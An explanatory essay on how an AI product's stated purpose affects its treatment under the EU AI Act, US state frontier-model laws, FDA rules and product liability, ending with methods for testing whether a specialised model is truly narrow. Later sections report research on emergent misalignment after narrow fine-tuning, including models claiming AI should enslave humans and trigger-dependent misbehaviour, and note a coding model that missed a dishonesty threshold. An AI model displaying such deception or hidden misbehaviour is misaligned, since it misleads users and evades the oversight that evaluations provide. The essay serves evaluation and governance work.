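Another company sells a general assistant "for every part of your business". Its terms of service forbid hiring decisions, but its sales page describes a recruitment agency that uses the assistant to shortlist candidates. This is almost exactly the case in paragraph 12, and the exclusion fails. The exemption is unlikely to help either, because the European Commission, in a recruitment example, denies it to a system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates are referred to employers. For the exclusion to work, the company would have to delete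 the customer story, repeat the exclusion in its manual and sales material, and probably change the slogan, because it covers every use.

The third product is harder to classify. A developer offers a coding model through an API, with a web page for trying it out. The documentation is about code, except for one sentence telling customers that they can also use the model for general chat, and it excludes no uses. Grok Code Fast 1 was described in much the same way. An authority could argue that the sentence permits any use and that nothing else restricts it. The developer could answer that its presentation of the product, taken as a whole, is about programming. I think the developer has the stronger argument unless it also advertises general chat or publishes example prompts about personnel matters.

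The developer could also argue that its API supplies only a model, while the high-risk class applies to AI systems. A model generally needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system, so each customer's finished product would need its own classification. This argument is weaker for the web page, which is probably a system. If a reseller advertises the model for screening job applicants, the reseller may have changed the model's purpose and become the provider.

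### Is the bar too high?

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, finds that the draft's general principles in some cases significantly broaden the high-risk rules beyond the earlier understanding of the Act. It says that duties expand considerably for providers of general-purpose systems who have not consistently excluded high-risk uses. To be consistent, a large provider would have to check years of blog posts, sales decks and sample prompts for examples of high-risk use, such as the assistant reading a job applicant's CV.

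The draft is also open to a legal objection, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use "specified" in the provider's information. It is hard to argue that a company's materials specify hiring if they never mention it. The draft also uses foreseeability to bring a use inside the intended purpose, although the Act uses foreseeable misuse for uses outside it. In the BioSemi case on medical devices, the EU's Court of Justice gave great weight to the manufacturer's purpose. Only that court can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

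The Commission would presumably answer that advertising a product for every use counts as specifying all of those uses. That seems right for the general assistant in the example above, but it is less convincing for a provider that has said little about what its product is for.

A company that really sells a coding tool can easily meet this standard, though, by saying so everywhere. The draft may even require too little of such a company, because paragraph 12 covers how the provider presents the system, not how people use it. A provider could keep its documents consistent while its logs filled up with job applications. The Council's abandoned text would have required the provider to act on misuse that it discovered, but these paragraphs do not.

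### Status and dates

The guidelines are still a draft, according to the European Commission's own page. Article 6 required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft in May, more than three months late. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation was extended from 23 June to 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

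Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark, and Secure Privacy advises companies that depart from them to document their reasons. A buyer can already use paragraph 12 as a checklist when comparing a developer's terms of service with its advertising.

The European Union has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product route, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament confirms both new dates in its timeline, updated in October 2026. It also notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

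Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. How much this exemption helps an AI company depends on whether its frequent model updates count as significant changes.

### Health chatbots in the United States

US law has no equivalent of Annex III, but a chatbot that answers health questions can be a medical device. Whether it is one depends on the provider's objective intent, so a notice that the product is "not medical advice" is one piece of evidence among others. In 2016, Congress removed some kinds of software from the definition of a device. Two of these exclusions matter for chatbots, and the FDA revised its guidance on both in January 2026.

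One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A chatbot that suggests a regular bedtime can qualify, but not if it offers to treat insomnia. The FDA's wider policy on general wellness products covers only low-risk products that make only wellness claims.

The 2026 revision allowed more products to count as wellness products if their makers keep to such claims. In July 2025, the FDA had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells fitness wristbands, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP called it a wellness feature, but the agency considered an estimate of blood pressure inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the new guidance, a non-invasive wearable that estimates blood pressure can be a wellness product if it meets certain conditions, including that the maker does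 not offer it for diagnosis or use it to prompt particular treatment. The FDA thus gave the maker's stated purpose more weight a few months before the Commission proposed to consider more than that stated purpose.

The other exclusion covers clinical decision support software, which advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, and it must let that professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA used to hold that software giving a single specific recommendation fell outside the exclusion. Since January 2026, it has said that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against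 such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The exclusion for clinical decision support does not cover a chatbot for the public, because the chatbot's users are not health professionals. The wellness exclusion does not cover a chatbot that tells someone what is probably causing their chest pain. The developer can then argue only that it never intended the chatbot for medicine. That is plausible for a general assistant with no medical marketing, but much less plausible if the developer advertises the assistant's skill at interpreting blood tests and puts "not medical advice" in the small print. The FDA can also decide not to enforce the rules against low-risk software, so a lack of action against a chatbot does not prove that the disclaimer worked.

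### What chatbots do despite the disclaimer

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether general models stay within the limits for software that is not a medical device. In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, they gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 instructions based on the FDA's criteria for decision support, then asked for help with a range of clinical scenarios. Both models kept to the limits in preventive care scenarios, but in emergencies they readily gave specific diagnoses or treatment advice that the FDA would regard as device output.

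Both models are now old, and the study's rates would not apply to current ones. The method is still useful because an assessor can put a product's stated limits into its instructions and check whether the answers stay within them. This directly tests a claim such as "for general information only". A failure would show that the company's description does not match what users get, but it would not make the product a device in law, because that depends on what the company intends.

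Medical disclaimers have become rare in AI models' answers. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave models released between 2022 and 2025 a set of 500 health questions. They also gave models that accept images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. The share of answers warning that the model was not a substitute for professional medical advice fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

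The study did not measure whether the warnings changed anyone's behaviour, and people may well have learned to skip them. Developers may also have cut warnings because users find constant disclaimers tiresome, so having fewer of them does not prove that developers want medical customers. But a developer that relies on "not medical advice" to limit its responsibility should be able to show where users see those words. If they appear only in the terms of service, most people asking about a rash or a scan will never read them.

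## Duties that a stated purpose does not remove

A company that keeps its coding model out of the EU's high-risk class still has to deal with a separate chapter of the AI Act. That chapter has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and its rules depend mostly on what the model can do. Frontier-model laws in three US states and product liability law also give a stated purpose some weight, but much less than the high-risk rules do.

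### When the EU treats a model as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can do many different kinds of task well. The definition applies regardless of how the provider places the model on the market, which probably refers to distribution, such as through an API or as a download. Both conditions describe the model, and nothing in the definition depends on which customers the provider has in mind.

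The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler test. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A common approximation of training compute is six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would therefore just pass 10^23 if trained on 17 trillion tokens.

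The Commission chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also counts code as text, so a coding model meets the second half of the test even if it generates only code.

The presumption can fail in either direction. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if it turns out to be competent at many tasks, and a model above it is not if it can do only a few. The Commission gives examples of the second kind, all with 10^24 operations of training:

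- transcribing speech, or reading text aloud
- sharpening images or filling in missing parts of them
- playing chess or video games
- modelling the weather
- composing songs from a text prompt
- producing sound effects, where the model can also generate speech but loses the thread within a short conversation

In each example the developer trained the model "specifically" for the task, but the Commission excludes a model only if it can competently perform nothing beyond a narrow set of tasks. Santalu and Belitz, in a law firm's summary titled *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, write that such models fall outside the definition because of their "narrow purpose". A developer could take that phrase to mean that a label is enough, which the guidelines do not support. Grok Code Fast 1 could hold a general conversation and beat an expert baseline on virology questions, so it would have had little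 chance of qualifying as narrow.

This status brings modest duties, which do not include safety testing. The provider must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

### Specialising a model does not make it a new one

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large initial training run as further development of the same model. If a company fine-tunes its general model on code and sells the result under a new name, the Commission still considers it the same model. The documentation must cover the coding version, and any systemic-risk duties that apply to the original also apply to that version. A coding model that the company trains from scratch would need its own classification.

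Different rules apply when another company fine-tunes the model. Santalu and Belitz explain that that company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the Commission presumes such a change when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^24, far more than most customers would use to adapt a model to their own code. A company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

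### The presumption of systemic risk

The safety duties apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a smaller group. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. By the same approximation, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

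The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that the model is an exception, as the developer of a specialised model would. But the Commission asks for evidence about the model's ability, such as benchmark results, forecasts, model size and training methods. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The provider of a model that leads in programming would probably struggle to make this argument, since programming is one of the things the most advanced models are known for.

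If a model is among the most advanced, the Commission does not accept safeguards the provider has adopted or plans to adopt as a reason to conclude that the model poses no systemic risk. The provider can cite those safeguards when it shows how it manages the risk, but the model stays in the systemic-risk class. I expect the Commission to treat restricting access to programmers in the same way, although the guidelines do not discuss that case.

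Actual use can also add duties. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and the Act's criteria include the number of users. The Commission could therefore designate a model that its developer described as a niche tool if many people came to use it.

### What the code of practice lets a provider shorten

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission notes that its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Before release, a provider that has signed the chapter identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable with a safety margin, and adds safeguards if it is not. The process always includes four risks: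 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A provider therefore could not leave out manipulation on the grounds that its model is intended for programming.

The code does allow several shortcuts. For example, a provider need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply to the model. If fine-tuning for programming has left a model's knowledge of biology unchanged, the earlier biology results may still be valid. This would not have let xAI reuse Grok 4's honesty results for its coding model, because the coding model did much worse on honesty.

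Another shortcut applies to a "similarly safe or safer model". After release, a provider normally gives independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. It can skip this for a given risk if the model is at least about as safe, on that risk, as a reference model that meets the code's criteria. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the same status, which depends partly on benchmark performance, can excuse the provider from independent external evaluations. The provider may also not need to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models.

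An AI provider that relies on a similar model is doing something like 510(k) clearance, in which a device maker relies on a similar device already on sale. A device maker starts by matching the intended use, whereas an AI provider has to match the risk, so a coding model could qualify as similar to a general assistant but not to another coding model.

Samwald and colleagues also exempt a model from the security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The developer's description of the model does not affect this exemption either.

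The code requires a provider to describe how it expects people to use the model and to explain the uncertainties in its assumptions. xAI's expectation that few people would use its coding model as a general assistant would be part of that description and one input to an estimate of probability. The provider would still have to show that the resulting risk was acceptable.

Santalu and Belitz explain that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

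### Three US state laws with one definition

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the largest models, and all three laws start from the same definition of a foundation model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a model that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these three conditions. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

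Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law in force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Duty to follow own framework | From the start | From the start | From January 2028 |
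| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations so far, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many coding models will therefore fall outside these laws because they are small, regardless of how their developers describe them.

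Three federal proposals were pending in December 2026. The news site Transformer describes them as also aimed at frontier AI, which suggests that their scope depends on how advanced a model is.

### Does "designed for generality" offer a way out?

A model must meet all three conditions, and the second mentions design. A developer could therefore argue that a model it designed for code is not a foundation model and that the law does not apply to it. The corresponding EU wording instead concerns what a model "displays" and is "capable" of.

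I think the argument is weak for a fine-tuned version of a general model. All three laws count the compute from the original training run plus the compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning" the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. That rule would achieve little if fine-tuning a model for one field took it outside the law. The condition also concerns how general the model's output is, rather than its purpose. A model built for coding still writes payroll software, games, documentation and explanations in plain English.

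California also requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model, stating its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. New York and Illinois require the same. The legislators therefore expected frontier models to have stated purposes, and they required developers to disclose those purposes rather than granting exemptions because of them.

The developer has a better argument if it trained the model from scratch almost entirely on code. It could then also dispute the first condition, although code repositories contain a lot of ordinary prose. A court would probably look at the training data and the advertising, much as US courts do when they infer the intended use of a device.

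The wording of the state laws could matter for a model that has narrow capabilities but is still dangerous. A very large model trained only on proteins, like ESM3, might meet none of the three conditions, because its training data is narrow, it produces one kind of output and it has few uses outside biology. The laws might then not cover it, even if it could help someone design a toxin.

The laws are also less clear than the EU's about customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers. It is harder to tell whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model is one, because the definition of compute includes the original training run and the laws have no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

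### When a developer departs from its own framework

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that does not comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It has no exception for specialised models.

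xAI's decision to release Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 is beyond its reach, because the law was not yet in force. But xAI kept selling the model in 2026, apparently until May, under a framework that still contained the dishonesty limit the model had missed. Several conditions would decide whether the Attorney General could have acted on that.

The revenue condition is the easiest to meet, because an affiliate's revenue counts and xAI had bought the social network X in 2025. It is less certain that the coding model was a frontier model, since a model built to be fast and cheap may well have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If it did, the penalty is doubtful. The Attorney General could still argue that xAI broke its framework, because the condition xAI set there covered any "system deployment", regardless of the model's size. However, the law defines a framework as protocols for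 managing catastrophic risk, and defines that risk by reference to frontier models.

The promise must also concern that kind of risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. xAI would have had trouble arguing that its limit on lying was too remote from this, because it had listed the limit under loss of control and declared that its December 2025 framework complied with the California law. It could still point out that it had described its thresholds as ones it "may utilize".

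A case was therefore conceivable for a few months, if the model was large enough. The same release today would not break a numerical limit, because xAI removed its limit in June 2026. SB 53 allows such a removal. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for the new version.

A developer could therefore also write an exemption for coding models into its framework before releasing one. California could not then punish the developer for departing from the framework, though critics could judge the exemption before the model's release. A developer that signed the EU code would have less freedom to write such an exemption, because it would have to justify its criteria for acceptable risk.

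Illinois's audits may make it harder for developers to deviate from the requirements without disclosing it. From 2028, an outside auditor will have to describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions. An auditor who compared xAI's model card with its framework would have noticed the missed limit.

### US product liability and foreseeable use

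None of these state laws would help someone who took a harmful dose of medicine on a model's advice, because one injury is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. That person would probably turn to product liability law, which requires makers to compensate people injured by defective products. In the United States it is mostly state law, so the details vary by state.

A manufacturer's duty of care usually covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a steering column injured a driver in a collision, and the company argued that collisions were not an intended use of its cars. The federal appeals court held that collisions were foreseeable and that General Motors had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), teenagers poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and one of them was burned. Maryland's highest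 court let a jury's verdict against the company stand. It was enough that Fabergé could foresee its highly flammable cologne coming near a flame, even if it could not foresee that exact use.

Makers do not have to guard against every conceivable misuse. A claim can fail if nobody could reasonably have expected the use, and in many states a careless user recovers less. But a use counts against the maker more readily in a liability case than under the FDA's rules on intended use. Under those rules, a company's knowledge of off-label use does not by itself prove intent, but in a liability case it is strong evidence that the use was foreseeable. A developer that writes in its model card that customers can use a coding model for general chat has largely conceded that such use is foreseeable.

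A warning helps, but it may not be enough. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. A maker that could reasonably design out a danger generally cannot just warn about it. The previous Restatement, from 1965, let makers assume that people would read and obey a warning.

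Drug companies can also usually satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass on what the patient needs to know. AI developers lack this protection because no one fills the doctor's role between, for example, a coding assistant and its user.

The greatest uncertainty is whether a model's answer counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher was not liable, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated differently. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned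 its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 partly settles this question for Europe by defining software, including AI and cloud software, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive, under which the status of software was disputed, still governs earlier products. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules, which may matter for models that developers keep updating.

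A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its presentation, including labels and instructions, and its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of attention, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so a "for coding only" clause in its terms of service would not work as a waiver.

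The directive also makes a case easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Information remains a gap, though, because according to the recitals it is not itself a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result under the old directive in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product.

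### A coding assistant that gives medical advice

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant with an open chat window. Its terms say the assistant is only for programming, but the company can see from its logs that users ask thousands of health questions a week. A programmer with a fever asks how much paracetamol he can take with his cold remedy. The assistant tells him to take the full daily dose, although the remedy already contains paracetamol. He follows this advice for several days and damages his liver.

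In an American court, the company would probably cite the mushroom book case first and argue that the assistant's answer was information. The programmer would reply that he is complaining about design, because the company released an assistant that answers dosage questions without asking what is in the other medicine. If the court accepts that, the use was foreseeable from the logs, and he must then show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The company's general assistant, built on the same model, may be one if it asks about other medicines or sends people to a pharmacist.

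The company's best remaining arguments concern the programmer's own conduct. If the assistant displayed a clear warning next to the answer, a jury might reduce his compensation or find that he would have taken the tablets anyway. A warning that appears only in terms he never opened will help the company much less.

Under the new EU directive, the programmer would not have to show that the company was careless. He would have to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, though disclosure rules would help him. The coding label would still count as part of the product's presentation, and a court might accept that people are entitled to expect less medical skill from a coding tool than from a health app. It is harder to accept that they should expect it to confidently recommend an overdose. The company would cite the horseradish case, and the programmer would answer that this software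 composed the advice itself, whereas a newspaper prints someone's words. The law on this point is unsettled, and he could lose because of it.

A real restriction would help the company much more than the label. If the assistant were an editor plug-in that could only propose changes to code, the user would have had to type his question into a file as a comment. The company could argue persuasively that it had no reason to expect this, and it could cite logs that contained almost no such questions.

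Labelling an assistant as a programming tool does not protect the company if a user writes a dose calculator for a clinic with it and the assistant silently introduces an error that harms a patient. The user was programming, which is what the company sold the assistant for. The company could still argue that the clinic should have tested the calculator before relying on it.

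## Checking whether a specialised model is narrow in what it can do

Several duties on general-purpose and frontier models depend on what a model can do, which an assessor can measure without settling what its developer intended. The result also shows how much protection depends on the stated intended use. It matters little who asks a coding model about viruses if it can't provide useful information about them, but if it can provide as much as the developer's general model, only the stated use or the product keeps users from getting that information.

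*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) includes a narrow model. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of language model, learned to sort users' requests to one app into a fixed list of categories. It scored 96.8% on that app but exactly 0% on a second one, because it can only output categories from its training. For the same reason, it cannot give medical advice. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, scored about 94% on both apps once it had each app's list.

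A model with narrow abilities can still cause problems in a product. In a separate test, RoBERTa recognised only 58.1% of the requests outside its list, compared with 85.6% for Claude. RoBERTa would have handled the rest as ordinary requests.

### How to test the claim

A coding model writes free text, so its limits are much harder to find than a classifier's. An assessor can start with general-knowledge tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, history and philosophy. The assessor can then test for dangerous abilities, for example with the biology part of WMDP, one of the tests xAI ran on Grok Code Fast 1. As *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains, the questions are fairly harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. For example, one question is which viral vector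 carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

Each question has four options, so blind guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made two other versions of the test. One leaves out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model under test rates each answer without seeing the rest. An assessor who uses the original test may credit a model with knowledge it doesn't have, which would be unfair to a developer who truthfully claims that the model is narrow.

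Multiple-choice tests measure factual knowledge but are a weak measure of practical ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, notes that general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 do well on biological research tasks when they have the right tools. A coding agent can run software, so it already has some of those tools, and an assessor should let it use them during the test.

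The assessor then runs the same tests, with the same settings, on the developer's general model and looks for scores from human experts. Comparing the specialised model with the general model shows how much ability the specialisation removed, and comparing it with the experts gives an idea of whether the remaining ability matters.

Assessors should also test the bare model, without the product's filters and instructions, as well as the product that customers use. If the bare model does well and the product does badly, only the product is narrow. Refusals can make a capable model look narrow, because a model that refuses a virology question gets the same zero as one that can't answer it. Assessors can count refusals separately, or ask the developer for a version without safeguards, like the one xAI used for its own ability tests. They can also add worked examples to the prompt, or briefly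 train the model in the field being tested. If a little training raises the score a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already.

The form of a question can also affect what an assessor finds. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen coding model that answered every question with code, whatever the subject. They could test the views it expressed only by placing questions inside a programming task. An assessor who had asked in plain English might have concluded that the model could not express any views.

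Suppose a developer's general model scores a hypothetical 85% on a biology test where guessing would score 25%. If the coding version scores 28%, and stays near that level after worked examples and some further training, the claim that it is narrow is well supported for biology. A score of 80% would refute the claim. At 60%, the coding version would be weaker than the general model but not narrow, as Grok Code Fast 1 was compared with Grok 4. The assessor has to repeat this test for each field that matters, since a model that does badly in biology may still do well in chemistry.

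### Why specialised models usually keep their general ability

Most coding models are first trained on text of all kinds, and they need much of that general knowledge. A programmer who asks for payroll software, for example, expects the model to have learned what income tax is. Later training on code mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. The paper found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and that further training on a relevant task quickly restores the hidden capability.

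OpenAI's coding models fit this description. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card*, the extra training data for that model emphasised a human-like coding style. Such training would not remove knowledge of biology, and OpenAI treated the model as High risk in biology and chemistry, as it did GPT-5. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a review on the forum LessWrong, notes that a later coding model did little better in biology than GPT-5.2, which was already treated as High risk, and describes this as unsurprising for a coding update.

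These models all come from one company, and a developer that trained a model from scratch almost entirely on code might get a different result. If so, it should be able to show this, because it will have both models and the tests.

### Whether narrow training disturbs safe behaviour

Specialisation can change how a model behaves while leaving its knowledge intact. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a small number of harmful training examples could undo a model's safety training. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) recounts that they also found some loss of safety after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions. Later work suggested that this happens because safety training often affects mainly the first few words of an answer.

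Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to harmless questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. They call this wider change in behaviour emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

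The same code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Training on secure code also didn't have this effect. Betley and colleagues infer that both the content of the answers and the apparent intent behind them affect what the model learns.

Testing whether a coding model refuses harmful requests could miss the problem, because the misaligned models still mostly refused openly harmful requests. They also gave more misaligned answers when they had to format their replies as Python code, as coding products often do. In some experiments, models misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a specific word.

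The 20% figure probably overstates how widespread the effect is, because it comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and compared the two on 240 prompts. Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in each of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

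Researchers disagree about how easily a developer can prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that, in five of the seven affected runs, they could stop before misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from their training runs that stopping early was not a simple fix. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and behaved better overall. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that, in Schreiber and Goldstein's appendix, early stopping removed the problem in one model but only suppressed it in another. A developer that relies on early stopping should therefore still test the finished model.

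The subject of the training matters as well. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of task performance. Some of this is unsurprising, since the test covered safety and harm, and the models had been trained to be careless about both. The kind of misbehaviour also differs, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), so one test is not enough. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommend harmful things directly.

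The researchers used deliberately bad data, so these results don't show that an ordinary coding model is malicious. A developer that trains on reviewed, working code is closer to the secure-code control group. But Schreiber and Goldstein saw some loss of alignment even after training on secure code, and large collections of real code contain many security flaws. An assessor can reasonably ask how the developer screened its training data, and for results from the same behaviour tests before and after the coding training. Intending the model only for coding doesn't remove the need for these tests, because the coding training might have changed the model's behaviour.

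### How medical and other specialist models compare

The best evidence on real specialist models comes from medicine, because many medical models are public and have a general version to compare them with. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries. The queries covered subjects such as overdoses, drug interactions and covert poisoning, and many sounded like normal clinical questions. Another AI model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

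Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries. UltraMedical, a medical version of the same model, did so for 61.2%. Two other medical versions had much lower rates, 4.8% and 23.9%. A medical version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 22.6%, about the same as the general model's 20.7%. Medical training thus reduced safety by anywhere from very little to a great deal, and the label "medical" is no guide to how much.

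Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, got a different result with harmful commands to a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another patient's medication. The medical model was safer than its general counterpart in seven of 14 pairs, and there was no significant difference overall. The UltraMedical models were among the safer ones here. A likely reason is that the general Llama models already had violation rates above 60%, so there was little caution for medical training to remove.

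Smaller comparisons are just as mixed:

- *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. It made biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, compared with 6 of 40 for the original, a gap that could still be chance.
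- *MedRiskEval* (2025) found that the MediPhi family of medical models stayed about as safe as their base model and refused nearly all unsafe requests in a general test.
- *TRIDENT* (2025) found some of the lowest safety scores among models specialised in law and finance, while closed general models such as GPT-4o did best.

Some of the gap in *TRIDENT* probably exists because large companies spend heavily on safety training for their general models, while a small team that adapts an open model may spend nothing. A specialist model from a large developer could therefore be quite safe, but the developer has to show that it is.

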